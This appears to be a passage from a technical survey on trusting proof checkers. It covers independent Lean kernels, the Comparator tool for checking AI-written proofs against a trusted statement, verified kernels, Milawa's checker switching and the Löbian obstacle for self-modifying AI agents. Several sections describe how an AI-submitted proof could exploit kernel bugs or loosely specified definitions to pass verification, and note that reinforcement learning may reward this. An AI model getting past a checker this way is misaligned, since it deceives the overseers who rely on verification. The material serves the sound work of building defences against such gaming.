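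Researchers disagree about whether second checkers are worth the trouble. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel missed, and argued that storing proofs for such checkers takes a lot of memory. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda caught every mistake that OpenAI's search had found. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), one of them, the universe bug in the table, would otherwise have survived a recheck in a separate process. Paulson's observation may still be true of published proofs, since OpenAI was looking for bugs and nobody had used these in a published proof. But a second checker would have rejected any proof that used them.

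But the second checker has to be independent. Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its developers had copied the relevant code from the official kernel. The Lean Kernel Arena tests many checkers on proofs they should accept and others they should reject, and its *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean and the official kernel probably share other bugs.

### Checking an AI-written proof against a fixed statement

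Lean files can run programs while Lean compiles them. A malicious file can therefore change what the theorem's text means, or tamper with the computer. Reservoir's *Comparator* describes a tool that protects against both. The engineers write the valve guarantee in their own trusted file, without a proof, and an AI system submits a second file that contains the same theorem with a proof. Comparator then works as follows:

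1. It compiles each file in a sandbox, which restricts what the code can change.
2. It exports the results as plain data that can't run any code.
3. It checks that both files use the same definitions in the theorem statement.
4. It checks that the proof uses only axioms on the engineers' list.
5. It replays the proof in Lean's kernel and, if the engineers choose, in nanoda.

The auditor then only has to unfold the definitions in the trusted file. If that file misstates the guarantee, Comparator will accept a proof of the wrong theorem. The engineers also have to trust the sandbox and Comparator.

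The protection is weaker if the trusted file leaves a definition for the AI system to fill in. Suppose the file requires an answer A, "true" or "false", and a proof that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to A. The submitted file could define A as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which would make the proof trivial. Comparator's documentation therefore requires another check, possibly by a person, for such files.

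Reservoir's *SafeVerify* is another tool that compares submitted proofs with a specification. A website of coding problems and a marketplace that pays for proofs both use it to check submissions. Since version 4.35, Lean has included a command that rechecks a project in a sandbox, optionally with four additional kernels. De Moura notes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that external checking doesn't yet scale to the largest projects, some of which exceed 50 million lines.

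Experts disagree about how long these defences will keep working. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two authors, Max and Thomas, bet $256 on whether an AI-written proof of a significant result would pass Comparator within a year and fool experienced Lean users for at least 48 hours. Max expects this to happen because reinforcement learning rewards models for getting past the checker. Thomas also expects AI systems to find more bugs, but he thinks hacks are brittle and experts can examine a suspicious proof in many ways. For example, writing out the malformed Collatz definition as ordinary source code and reading it back in makes Lean report an error before the definition reaches the kernel.

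### Verified checkers

A verified checker comes with a proof that it accepts only valid proofs. These projects prove different things and rely on different assumptions.

| Checker | What the proof covers | What it assumes or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| HOL Light's kernel in CakeML | Every theorem the kernel produces is true in the set-theoretic models of HOL | A set theory with an infinite set; HOL4, which checked the proof |
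| MetaRocq | A checker for most of Rocq's language follows the typing rules | That computation in Rocq's theory always terminates; some features of the real kernel are missing |
| Lean4Lean | Parts of the checker follow Lean's rules | As of August 2026, the consistency proof did not cover inductive types |
| Con-leche, for Lean | Everything the checker accepts has a model in set theory | Consistency of that set theory; Lean's official kernel, which checked the proof; the compiler and runtime |
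| Metamath Zero | Its compiler produces proofs about a program's machine code | A formal description of the x86 processor; a verifier proved correct down to the binary was still a goal in Carneiro's dissertation |

Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, built the HOL Light proof in layers. They first defined what HOL's statements mean in set theory and proved that each rule of inference preserves truth. Next they wrote the kernel as functions in HOL, closely following HOL Light's source code, and proved that the functions implement those rules. A tool then translated the functions into CakeML, a programming language with a formal semantics, and produced a proof that the translation was correct. Carneiro reports that the verification now extends to the binary.

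Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits what such a project can prove. Kumar and colleagues could still prove the soundness of HOL's rules inside HOL, because soundness doesn't require a model to exist. Their consistency proof does require one, and HOL cannot prove that it has a model unless it is inconsistent. They therefore explicitly assumed that a suitable set theory exists. They needed no such assumption to prove the consistency of HOL without its axiom of infinity. MetaRocq needs its assumption about termination for the same reason, since Rocq could prove its own consistency if it could prove that assumption.

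Con-leche is a checker for Lean, written in Lean. It can check the whole of Mathlib in about 100 seconds with eight threads, and executes fewer instructions than the official kernel. Anthropic's Claude wrote both the checker and a proof that rules out programming mistakes in it, closely supervised by Joachim Breitner. A bug in Lean's compiler could still make the compiled program accept a false theorem. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved with the tool Aeneas that the Rust version follows the same algorithm. Running both versions protects against such a bug unless the Rust compiler has it too.

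A checker's approval of its own correctness proof isn't persuasive by itself, and Carneiro compares it to a suspect vouching for their own honesty. If the checker's code is short, a person can also read it. People and programs tend to make different mistakes, so they are less likely to both miss the same error.

### Recording what people joined by hand

The auditor then lists every step that no kernel has checked. For the valve, the list might include a file of renamings, a hypothesis copied from another prover, and the claim that Run describes the controller.

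If a formal proof is meant to support a written one, the checks should also cover whether the two match. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations with its Lean version and found that the two arguments do not correspond. The Lean theorem still has a valid proof, but that proof doesn't show that every step of the written argument is right.

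#### Flyspeck

Flyspeck completed a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture in 2014. The conjecture says that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the usual pyramid of oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. The final HOL Light theorem has the form:

(N ∧ C) → K

Here K is the Kepler conjecture, N is a collection of several hundred inequalities, and C is a classification of the graphs that could describe a counterexample. The project proved the inequalities in separate HOL Light sessions, run in parallel because they needed thousands of hours of processor time. *PxTP 2013*, edited by Blanchette and Urban (2013), describes how the project also used outside programs for linear programming and other calculations, and how Alexey Solovyev brought the linear programming into HOL Light.

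For the Flyspeck project's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow proved the classification of tame graphs in Isabelle/HOL, using a verified program that enumerates the graphs. The project then restated the result by hand in HOL Light as an assumption, without proving it there. No kernel checks that the Isabelle theorem implies the HOL Light statement.

A mistake that made C weaker than the Isabelle theorem would be harmless, because K would then follow from a weaker assumption. But if C is too strong, it could be false, and a false assumption implies anything. The HOL Light proof of the implication would then still be valid, but it would give no support to the Kepler conjecture.

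The main reasons to trust this join are that both provers use higher-order logic and that the classification concerns finite lists of numbers. The classification therefore needs relatively few definitions, and a person can compare the two provers' versions line by line. Importing the proof would be better, but the proof relies on running the enumeration as compiled code, and replaying that calculation as primitive inferences would take an extremely long time.

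Thomas Hales, who led the Flyspeck project, lists the Kepler conjecture among formalised theorems in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). He defines a formal proof there as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics. Flyspeck's parts fit that definition, but the link between the two provers depends on human comparison.

#### seL4

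seL4 is a small operating system kernel. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL that its C code follows its specification. Processors run machine code, however, so the guarantee still depended on the compiler. In 2013, Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Klein extended it to the binary that an ordinary version of the GCC compiler had produced from 9,500 lines of C:

1. In Isabelle, they converted each C function into a simple graph of operations and proved the conversion correct.
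2. In HOL4, they used a formal description of the ARM processor to derive what the machine code does, and expressed the result in the same graph language.
3. They used SMT solvers to compare the two graphs for each function. These are automated programs that search for values satisfying a set of formulas, here an input on which the binary does something that the C code does not allow.

The Isabelle and HOL4 parts of the argument meet at the graph language. Each system has its own definition of what a graph means, and another program turns the graph comparison into problems for the solvers. No single kernel has checked a theorem that the binary meets seL4's specification. The trust base includes the comparison program and the solvers, and a solver that wrongly reported "no difference" could hide a compiler error.

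Many mistakes in joining Isabelle and HOL4 would make the comparison fail, which is one reason to trust the join. For instance, if the two systems interpreted addition differently, the solvers would usually find a difference even for a correct binary. The comparison also removes the older assumption that Isabelle's description of C matches GCC's treatment of it, because the binary would fail the comparison if the two differed on some part of seL4's code.

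The engineers would still have to record what the comparison leaves out. It does not cover seL4's assembly routines or the memory accesses that control hardware. At GCC's optimisation level 2, it worked for most but not all of the kernel's functions.

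## Replacing the proof checker itself

The verified checkers described so far all had correctness proofs before anyone relied on them. A few provers can also replace their checker while they run. They check a proof that the new checker is acceptable, then switch to it. The new checker is in effect a different proof system, because it accepts steps that the old one would reject.

The usual reason for replacing a proof checker is speed. Harrison (1995), in *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving*, gives an example that goes back to Stanisław Leśniewski in 1929. A formula built only from variables and "if and only if" (≡), such as (p ≡ q) ≡ (q ≡ p), is provable exactly when every variable occurs an even number of times. An ordinary checker needs a proof with every step written out, but a checker based on Leśniewski's theorem could just count how often each variable occurs. Harrison's term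 for using a theorem about proofs to avoid writing the proofs is "computational reflection".

### Milawa's switch command

Jared Davis built Milawa, the smaller relative of ACL2, around this idea. Its kernel is 1,700 lines of Lisp. The first 800 define the original proof checker, which Davis calls Level 1, and the rest mainly process commands. One of these commands, switch, replaces the checker. It works as follows:

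1. The user defines the new checker as a function in Milawa's logic. Like the original, it takes an alleged proof, together with the current axioms, theorems and function names, and returns true or false.
2. The user proves the fidelity claim, which states that whatever the new checker accepts has a proof that the original checker accepts. The checker currently in use checks this proof.
3. The user gives the switch command. The kernel confirms that it has the fidelity claim among its theorems, and uses the new checker from then on.

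Let New(x) and Old(p) mean that the new and the original checker accept x and p as proofs, and let concl(x) be the formula that x is supposed to prove. The fidelity claim is then:

∀x (New(x) → ∃p (Old(p) ∧ concl(p) = concl(x)))

The full version also begins with "for all axioms, theorems and function names", so it still applies after the user adds new definitions. The claim limits only what the checker may accept. As Davis and Myreen note, a checker that rejected every proof would satisfy it, and installing that checker would be safe but useless.

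To prove the claim, Davis had to show that each new kind of step could be expanded into old ones. Suppose the new checker accepts the step from A ∨ B to B ∨ A, which is not one of the original rules. Two of the original rules are:

- For any A, ¬A ∨ A.
- From A ∨ B and ¬A ∨ C, infer B ∨ C.

With A in place of C, the second rule combines A ∨ B and ¬A ∨ A into B ∨ A. Davis wrote a function that builds this longer proof from any proof of A ∨ B, and proved in Milawa's logic that the result always passes the original checker and has the right conclusion. As Moore emphasises in *Milawa*, the new checker never has to run the function to generate the longer proof, because Davis has proved that it exists.

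### When the definition and the program differ

The fidelity claim is about a function in Milawa's logic, but the kernel runs a compiled program. If the program behaves differently from the function, the claim provides no assurance about what the kernel does.

Harrison describes two older systems that faced this problem. In FOL, a reasoning system from around 1980, users could attach any program to a symbol, so they could make 1 + 1 evaluate to 1. NQTHM, the predecessor of ACL2, installed a user's simplification program only after proving that it never changed the value of an expression. But numbers in NQTHM's logic had no upper limit, while those in its Lisp system wrapped around without warning when they grew too large. A checker that tests equations by adding up both sides would have been correct as defined in the logic, but when run it might have accepted an equation between a huge number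 and a small one. Robert Boyer and J Moore guarded against this with an addition function that fails at the limit. Harrison considers their approach careful but informal.

Milawa narrows the gap by making the logic and the programming language almost the same. Both have only natural numbers, symbols and pairs, and each basic function of the logic has a Lisp counterpart. When a user defines a function, the kernel adds the definition to the logic as an axiom and passes the same definition to the Lisp compiler.

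Milawa's logic has no symbol for "there is", so the fidelity claim uses a function that picks a proof of a given formula if one exists. The function's axiom doesn't provide a way to compute it, so its Lisp counterpart stops with an error. Any run that finishes normally therefore agrees with the logic.

Davis and Magnus Myreen later proved this agreement in HOL4. They showed that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel's source code follows the logic, and that a Lisp runtime called Jitawa executes the code correctly. Jitawa consists of 8,200 verified machine instructions, and a small unverified C program allocates memory and starts it. Their final theorem is that Milawa, running on Jitawa, never proves a false statement, whichever checkers its users install.

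### From Level 1 to Level 11

Davis wanted the last checker to be a complete automated prover. Myreen and Davis (2011), in *A Verified Runtime for a Verified Theorem Prover*, give its size as about 2,000 functions and 100,000 lines, compared with 100 functions and 800 lines for the original checker. A proof of the prover's fidelity using only the original rules would have been far too large to write down. Davis therefore introduced ten new checkers, Levels 2 to 11, each of which makes the next fidelity proof shorter.

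Level 1 checks the fidelity proof for Level 2, Level 2 checks the one for Level 3, and so on. All ten fidelity claims refer back to Level 1. Once Level 2's claim is established, everything Level 2 accepts has a Level 1 proof, including Level 3's claim. The same reasoning applies at each later level, so Davis (2009) concludes in *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* that anyone who trusts Level 1 can trust Level 11.

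The first switch, to Level 2, was the hardest because its proof could use only the original rules. Level 2 adds 26 rules for manipulating "or" and "not", one of which replaces eight Level 1 steps. The proof that Level 2 is faithful involves 421 definitions and 4,188 theorems and takes up 1.7 gigabytes. The whole chain has 2,081 definitions, 13,563 theorems and 8.4 gigabytes of proofs. Jitawa takes five days to check it, about eight times as long as a standard Lisp system takes.

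Davis and Myreen built the same moderately difficult proof at every level to show the benefit of each level. They measured its size in Lisp pairs, the units that make up Milawa's data.

| Level | What it adds | Size (million pairs) | Checking time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Basic propositional rules | 8,289 | 524 |
| 3 | Rules about equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 89 |
| 4 | Groundwork for handling goals | 1,117 | 47 |
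| 5 | Reasoning from assumed equalities | 1,049 | 52 |
| 6 | The core method for splitting a goal into cases | 426 | 46 |
| 7 | The full case-splitting tool | 222 | 31 |
| 8 | Rewriting, with a record of the major steps | 171 | 24 |
| 9 | Rewriting without a record | 129 | 7 |
| 10 | Rewriting with rules that have conditions | 58 | 8 |
| 11 | All remaining proof tools | 27 | 3 |

The Level 1 attempt used more than 25 gigabytes of memory before it was abandoned. Other proofs would give different figures, since a proof with few case distinctions gains little from Level 6.

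Davis used the Level 11 prover to find the fidelity proofs before there was any reason to trust it. Another program then expanded each proof into steps that the level below could check. If Level 11 had made a mistake, the lower level would have rejected the result.

### Why Gödel's theorem does not block the switch

By Gödel's second theorem, Milawa's logic cannot prove its own consistency, and so it can't prove that its checker accepts only true statements. The fidelity claim doesn't require this, because it only compares one checker with another. Let F be the logic, and write Prov_new for provability according to the new checker. For each statement A, the claim gives

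F ⊢ Prov_new(⌜A⌝) → Prov(⌜A⌝)

which is much weaker than Prov(⌜A⌝) → A. The original checker satisfies its own fidelity claim trivially, since every proof it accepts is a proof it accepts. If the original rules allowed a false theorem, the new checker could accept that theorem too.

The kernel goes one step beyond this implication. When the new checker accepts a proof of A, F can prove that A has an old proof, but the kernel adds A itself to its theorems. Harrison explains that this step yields no new theorems if F is 1-consistent, because F then proves "there is a proof of A" only when there is one.

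Consistency alone does not make it safe for a kernel to replace its checker. The theory PA + H is consistent, but it includes the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. It therefore proves that Peano arithmetic proves every statement, and so that PA + H does too. This makes the fidelity claim provable for any checker, including one that accepts "130 ≤ 100". A kernel like Milawa's, built on PA + H, would install that checker and become inconsistent. Milawa avoids this because its logic is sound, as the HOL4 proof shows. HOL can prove this without contradicting Gödel because it is stronger than Milawa's logic.

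A prover also can't include the extra step in its own definition of provability without some restriction. Suppose Prov* covered proofs that use the step, including proofs about such proofs, and met Löb's three conditions. F would then prove Prov*(⌜Prov*(⌜A⌝)⌝) → Prov*(⌜A⌝) for every A. By Löb's theorem, F would prove Prov*(⌜A⌝), and the step would turn this into A, so every formula would be provable. The developers of Nuprl, a constructive proof assistant, avoided this by giving each use of the step a number and letting it rely only on proofs whose own uses have lower numbers. Milawa doesn't need numbers because its fidelity claims always refer to Level 1, which doesn't use the step.

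### Requiring truth instead of an old proof

Fidelity is a syntactic test that depends only on which proofs exist. A replacement checker that passes it can make a prover faster but cannot let it prove new theorems. Suppose the valve engineers want to adopt Cons(F), the statement that F is consistent, as a new axiom. If F is consistent, Cons(F) is true but has no proof in F, so a checker that accepts it fails the test.

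An alternative is a semantic test, which the new checker passes if everything it accepts is true. A checker that accepts Cons(F) could pass this test. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar suggest building an extensible version of HOL based on the semantic test, and leave open how the two tests would compare in practice.

However, F can't prove that any useful checker passes the semantic test. It can't even prove this of the checker it already has, since that would establish Cons(F). F also can't state the test in full, because Tarski proved that a consistent formalism of this kind cannot define truth for all of its own statements. One has to state the test for a single statement at a time, or for truth in a particular model, and prove it from assumptions that go beyond F.

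### HOL Light inside HOL Light

John Harrison's verification of HOL Light, from 2006, shows how far beyond. Harrison, in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, described HOL's formulas and rules as data in HOL Light, defined what the formulas mean in terms of sets, and proved that the rules derive only true formulas. HOL Light could not go on to prove its own consistency, so Harrison followed a suggestion of Rob Arthan's and proved two neighbouring results:

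- HOL ⊢ Cons(HOL without the axiom of infinity)
- HOL + I ⊢ Cons(HOL), where I is a new axiom about the sizes of sets

Both proofs build a model in which each type is a set. Without the axiom of infinity, the model can have just one individual. It has two truth values, and there are only finitely many functions from one finite set to another, so every type in it is finite. All the types then fit inside a single infinite set, and full HOL has such a set.

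The axiom of infinity ensures that there are at least as many individuals as natural numbers. The properties of individuals form a larger type, the properties of those properties a larger one still, and so on. HOL cannot prove that there is a set larger than all of these. The axiom I states that there is a set that is larger than the set of natural numbers and, whenever it is larger than some set, is also larger than that set's power set. ZF proves that such a set exists, so the axiom should not worry anyone who accepts ordinary set theory.

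Harrison argues that the first result is useful even though most HOL proofs use the axiom of infinity, because nearly all the implementation bugs in HOL provers have involved renaming variables, and these would cause a contradiction with or without the axiom. One such bug can arise because HOL treats two variables with the same name but different types as different variables. If the first x in λx. x is a truth value and the second has the unspecified type α, the function ignores its input and returns the other variable. If a user then sets α to the type of truth values and the prover doesn't rename anything, the two variables become one, and the function returns its input instead. HOL Light's code for preventing this is intricate, and Harrison was relieved to have proved it correct.

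The verification left out the rules for defining new constants and types. It also used a simplified model of the OCaml code, without pointer comparisons. Harrison knew of one flaw that the model did not capture. OCaml's strings could be changed after creation, so the kernel did not fully protect terms that contained them.

A bug in HOL Light might have let it accept a false proof of its own correctness. Harrison thinks it unlikely that a bug nobody had met in other work would appear in this particular proof. Obua's import tool also allows Isabelle/HOL, which is organised quite differently, to recheck the proof.

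Later projects closed most of the gaps. The CakeML verification of HOL Light's kernel covers the definition rules, and *Candle* (2025) extends the result to a complete prover that closely imitates HOL Light. Its correctness theorem applies to the prover's machine code and states that every fact it exports is valid in higher-order logic.

### Inner and outer HOL

A soundness theorem like Harrison's is about formulas as data. Suppose the engineers know that the formula for the valve's bound is provable in the version of HOL described inside HOL4. By soundness, the formula is then true in every model of that described logic. To use the bound in further proofs, they would still need it as a HOL4 theorem about HOL4's own numbers.

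Fallenstein and Kumar supplied the missing connection in 2015. They call the logic described as data inner HOL, and the logic in which they reason about it outer HOL. For a given statement φ, their program works roughly like this:

1. It assumes a type μ whose elements behave like the sets of set theory.
2. It copies the outer objects that φ involves, such as numbers and lists, into μ, so that different objects have different copies.
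3. It builds a model of inner HOL out of the copies. The inner symbol for "successor", for example, stands for the copy of the outer successor function.
4. It works through φ piece by piece, and proves that the inner version of each piece denotes the copy of the outer piece. At the end, it has proved that ⌜φ⌝ is true in the model exactly when φ holds.
5. By soundness, if ⌜φ⌝ is provable, then it is true in this model, so φ holds.

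The result is the reflection principle Prov(⌜φ⌝) → φ, as a theorem of outer HOL under an assumption about μ. Step 4 is a kind of alignment between a logic and a description of that logic. The program can also produce the theorem when φ is false, which then implies that φ is unprovable. However, φ may not mention μ, because μ cannot contain a copy of itself.

The engineering was harder than the theory suggested. According to *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Fallenstein worked, the main difficulties came from HOL's type variables. A single HOL constant can apply to many types, and the model has to give it the right meaning for each type that φ uses. The program therefore marks each copied object with its type, so that objects of different types never become the same set.

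When φ is ⊥, the reflection principle states that HOL is consistent, so the assumption about μ cannot be a theorem of HOL. Fallenstein and Kumar assume that μ is larger than the type of individuals and has the size of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, which means:

- μ is uncountable.
- If a set is smaller than μ, then so is the set of all its subsets.
- If a collection is smaller than μ and so is each set in it, then their union is smaller than μ.

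Harrison's axiom I amounts to the first two conditions. The third makes the assumption much stronger. ZFC proves that sets satisfying I exist, but if ZFC is consistent, it can't prove that an inaccessible cardinal exists, because such a cardinal would give a model of ZFC. Fallenstein and Kumar acknowledge that they assume more than a model of HOL requires. They wanted to base their description of set theory on an assumption familiar to set theorists.

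### Updates that can change the update mechanism

The reflection principle is useful for systems that install new versions of themselves. Suppose the valve controller accepts software updates over a network. The engineers could require every update to leave the update mechanism unchanged and to come with a proof that the new version keeps the setting at or below 100. They would then have to justify the proof checker and the reflection principle only once.

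Allowing updates that also change the mechanism is harder. The proof that comes with a new version then has to cover every later version that the new mechanism might accept. This requires reflection inside the proof, and the principle above can't be repeated there. Trusting a proof in inner HOL, which didn't assume an inaccessible cardinal, required assuming one in outer HOL. If the inner proof also assumes one, outer HOL needs two, one larger than the other. By Gödel's theorem, the outer assumption always has to be stronger than the inner one.

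Fallenstein and Kumar solve this with a technique called model polymorphism. They define a chain of assumptions, LCA(n, P), about a set P:

- LCA(0, P) means that the individuals fit inside P.
- LCA(n + 1, P) means that P is strongly inaccessible and has a smaller subset Q for which LCA(n, Q) holds.

So LCA(n, μ) means that μ is at the top of a chain of n nested inaccessible cardinals. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and the versions it permits, keep the setting within bounds through t updates. The controller installs v only if it comes with a HOL proof of

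∀t (LCA(t, μ) → Safe(t, v))

For every version v, Fallenstein and Kumar's theorem is that if inner HOL proves this formula, then

∀t (LCA(t + 1, μ) → Safe(t, v))

Trusting the proof therefore costs one extra cardinal, while installing the update uses up one of the t updates. The two changes cancel out, so every version can demand the same kind of proof from the next. (The technique gets its name from the proof of the theorem, which may use a different model for each t.)

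In the countdown for t = 2, let v₀ be the first version, and suppose the engineers have proved that v₀ keeps the setting within bounds until somebody replaces it. They assume LCA(2, μ) and want to prove Safe(2, v₀).

1. Suppose v₀ installs v₁. It must have checked a proof of ∀t (LCA(t, μ) → Safe(t, v₁)). By the theorem with t = 1, LCA(2, μ) implies Safe(1, v₁). This holds for every v₁ that v₀ could install, so Safe(2, v₀) follows.
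2. The proof that came with v₁ had to cover the case t = 1, with LCA(1, μ) as its assumption. Suppose v₁ installs v₂ after checking a proof of the same form. By the theorem with t = 0, LCA(1, μ) implies Safe(0, v₂). Together with an ordinary proof about v₁'s own behaviour, this gives Safe(1, v₁).
3. The proof that came with v₂ had to cover the case t = 0, where LCA(0, μ) provides no inaccessible cardinal. None is needed, because Safe(0, v₂) is only about how v₂ behaves before any further update. An ordinary proof about the valve routine is enough.

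Two updates thus require two nested cardinals, and t updates require t of them. To cover any number of updates, the engineers must assume LCA(t, μ) for every t. This holds if μ is an inaccessible cardinal with infinitely many others below it. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that the assumption also follows from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, which is a much stronger assumption but not an unusual one in set theory.

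The bound on the valve's safety, like any bound, only requires the large cardinals to be consistent with HOL, whether or not they exist. If a run broke the bound within t updates, HOL could refute Safe(t, v₀), and therefore LCA(t, μ).

Kumar and Fallenstein went on to apply the technique to a simulated robot that can rewrite its own program. In their slides, *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (2017), they report that the reflection program scaled badly, because its running time grew faster than the number of definitions. The robot's proofs needed many definitions, including a description of the simulated world and the machinery of model polymorphism. Kumar and Fallenstein had begun a second version that takes as many definitions as possible as axioms. The project still looked feasible, but they estimated it would take another four person-years, on top of more than 25 that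 had already gone into the tools it builds on.

### Does reflection pay off?

In the 1995 survey, Harrison doubted that computational reflection was worth the effort. Supporters of reflection argued that LCF-style provers must be hopelessly slow, because every theorem has to be derived using the primitive rules. Harrison found neither theory nor measurements to support this. Many proof procedures spend most of their time searching, and the search can take place outside the kernel. For instance, any program can look for the factors of a polynomial, and the prover only has to multiply them to confirm the answer.

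Harrison also tried a hard case, binary decision diagrams. These are compact representations of logical formulas used in hardware verification, and their efficiency depends on data structures that seem ill-suited to step-by-step proof. Harrison's LCF-style version ran about 40 times slower than a direct program, but he argued that a constant factor like this, though annoying, seldom makes a feasible proof infeasible. The procedures that would gain most from reflection tend to use arrays and shared data, which also make programs hardest to verify. At the time, NQTHM was the only major prover that had put reflection to practical use, and its users seldom needed it.

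Some theorems have only impossibly long proofs. For any computable function f, there is a sentence φ equivalent to "every proof of φ is longer than f(⌜φ⌝)". If φ were false, it would have a short proof, and the system would have proved a falsehood. In a sound system, φ is therefore true, and one can prove it by checking that none of the finitely many short candidates is a proof of φ. But Harrison knew of no such theorem in ordinary mathematics, and a prover with reflection would still have theorems whose proofs in that prover are all impossibly long.

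Milawa is some evidence for the other side, since Level 11 takes three minutes to check the proof that was too large to build at Level 1. But Level 1 needs the whole proof in a file, while the kernel of a typical LCF-style prover can discard each step once it has been used. Davis and Myreen also expect proofs in higher-order logic to be much shorter than Level 1 proofs.

Fallenstein and Kumar reply by citing the four colour theorem, which states that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. Georges Gonthier's formal proof in Coq relied heavily on ssreflect, a library for computational reflection. This kind of reflection keeps the existing checker. The user defines a decision procedure in Coq's logic and proves that its answers are correct, and the kernel then runs it by conversion. This avoids a separate translation into Lisp, which could introduce a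 mismatch between the definition and the program. However, the kernel's evaluator has to be correct, and the Coq bug of 2015 was in that evaluator.

Flyspeck's graph classification is a harder case for Harrison's argument that constant factors seldom matter, because replaying its compiled calculation in HOL Light would be very slow. Harrison warned in 1995 that reflection makes it hard to produce a low-level record that another program can check. Moving a theorem proved this way to another prover requires moving the program and its correctness proof, then running the program there again.

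## Certifying a successor that reasons in a different system

In all the transfers and replacements described so far, people made the final decision. Suppose instead that an AI system, the parent, runs the valve, designs its own successor and has to decide whether to hand over control. If the successor reasons in another formalism, the parent can translate its proofs and prove that the translation is sound. Even then, the parent cannot prove that everything the successor does will be safe.

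### An agent that acts only on proofs

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this kind of decision in a 2013 draft for MIRI, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Their agent takes an action only if it has proved, in a formalism T, that the action will achieve its goal or change nothing important. Building a successor is an action, so it needs such a proof too. A design "tiles" if agents with that design approve successors that share it.

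Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also require the parent to approve the successor without working out each of its future actions. They call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. If the parent could foresee every action, the successor would hardly be an improvement. The parent must therefore rely on general facts, such as "the successor never moves the valve without a proof that the move is safe".

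For the valve, let Safe(b) mean that action b keeps the setting at or below 100 from then on. Let Approves(b) mean that the successor approves b, and suppose it takes only actions it has approved. The parent will install the successor if T proves

∀b (Approves(b) → Safe(b))

### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose first that the successor also reasons in T, and approves an action only when it finds a proof in T that the action is safe. Write Prov_T(A) for "T proves A", without the corner quotes. The parent's argument would have three lines, for every action b:

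1. Approves(b) → Prov_T(Safe(b)). The parent can prove this by examining the successor's program.
2. Prov_T(Safe(b)) → Safe(b).
3. Approves(b) → Safe(b). This follows from lines 1 and 2.

Line 2 is a reflection principle for T. By Löb's theorem, T proves it for a particular action only if T proves that the action is safe. If T proved line 2 for every action, it would therefore prove that setting the valve to 130 is safe. T also proves that this setting is unsafe, so T would be inconsistent. If the successor eventually approves every action that has a proof, lines 2 and 3 are equivalent, so no other argument can avoid line 2.

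Let A be the statement that a particular action is safe, and suppose T proves Prov_T(A) → A. By Löb's theorem, T then proves A. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) gives the proof in a form that applies to knowledge and belief as well as to provability. The proof uses a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then A".

1. By the definition of L, T proves L → (Prov_T(L) → A).
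2. By Löb's first two conditions, T then proves Prov_T(L) → (Prov_T(Prov_T(L)) → Prov_T(A)).
3. By the remaining condition, T proves Prov_T(L) → Prov_T(Prov_T(L)). Hence it proves Prov_T(L) → Prov_T(A).
4. With the supposition, this gives Prov_T(L) → A.
5. Step 4 is what L states, so T proves L.
6. T therefore proves Prov_T(L), and by step 4 it proves A.

Nothing in the argument depends on whether the action is in fact safe.

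Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, illustrates the consequences with a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it in the same system. When the assistant reports a proof of A, the machine cannot conclude A until it has fetched the proof and checked every line, although it knows in advance that the check will succeed. If the proof is extremely long, the machine may be able to prove that it exists but unable to check it.

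Weaver notes that the designers can easily repair these two cases by letting the machine act on "A is provable" whenever it could act on A. But this does not help the valve's parent, which has no report about a particular action and needs a general statement about all actions.

Suppose the successor decides on every action within a fixed time. T can then confirm each decision by calculation. If the successor rejects b, T proves that it does, and if it approves b, T proves Safe(b). Either way, T proves Approves(b) → Safe(b), and the parent can establish this about T:

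∀b Prov_T(Approves(b) → Safe(b))

The parent still cannot drop "Prov_T", and Weaver shows that no consistent system of this kind can always do so. T proves that, for every number g, it proves "g does not code a proof of 0 = 1". This holds because either g codes no such proof, which a calculation confirms, or T is inconsistent and proves everything. Dropping "Prov_T" would turn this result into a proof of Cons(T), which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

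Limiting the length of proofs does not remove the obstacle either. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of at most k symbols. Suppose T proves that, for all large k, a statement A(k) is true if it has a proof within that limit. Then, for all sufficiently large k, T has a proof of A(k) within the limit. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) restates the theorem for a concrete proof system and shows that the system meets the conditions Critch had assumed. T can justify trusting proofs up to any one fixed length, but it cannot use one general argument to do so for every large k.

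### A successor with its own system

Now let the successor reason in a different formalism T′, with its own formula Safe′(b) for safety. Suppose the parent has proved in T that a translation τ from T′ to T is sound and that τ(Safe′(b)) is equivalent to Safe(b). The table shows what the parent can conclude from these two results.

| | What T proves, for every b | Reason | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
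| 1 | Approves(b) → Prov_T′(Safe′(b)) | The successor's program | Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's setup, with T′ for T |
| 2 | Prov_T′(Safe′(b)) → Prov_T(τ(Safe′(b))) | The translation is sound | The standard definition, stated inside T |
| 3 | Prov_T(τ(Safe′(b))) → Prov_T(Safe(b)) | The two formulas are equivalent | Inference, from Löb's first two conditions |
| 4 | Approves(b) → Prov_T(Safe(b)) | Lines 1 to 3 | Inference |
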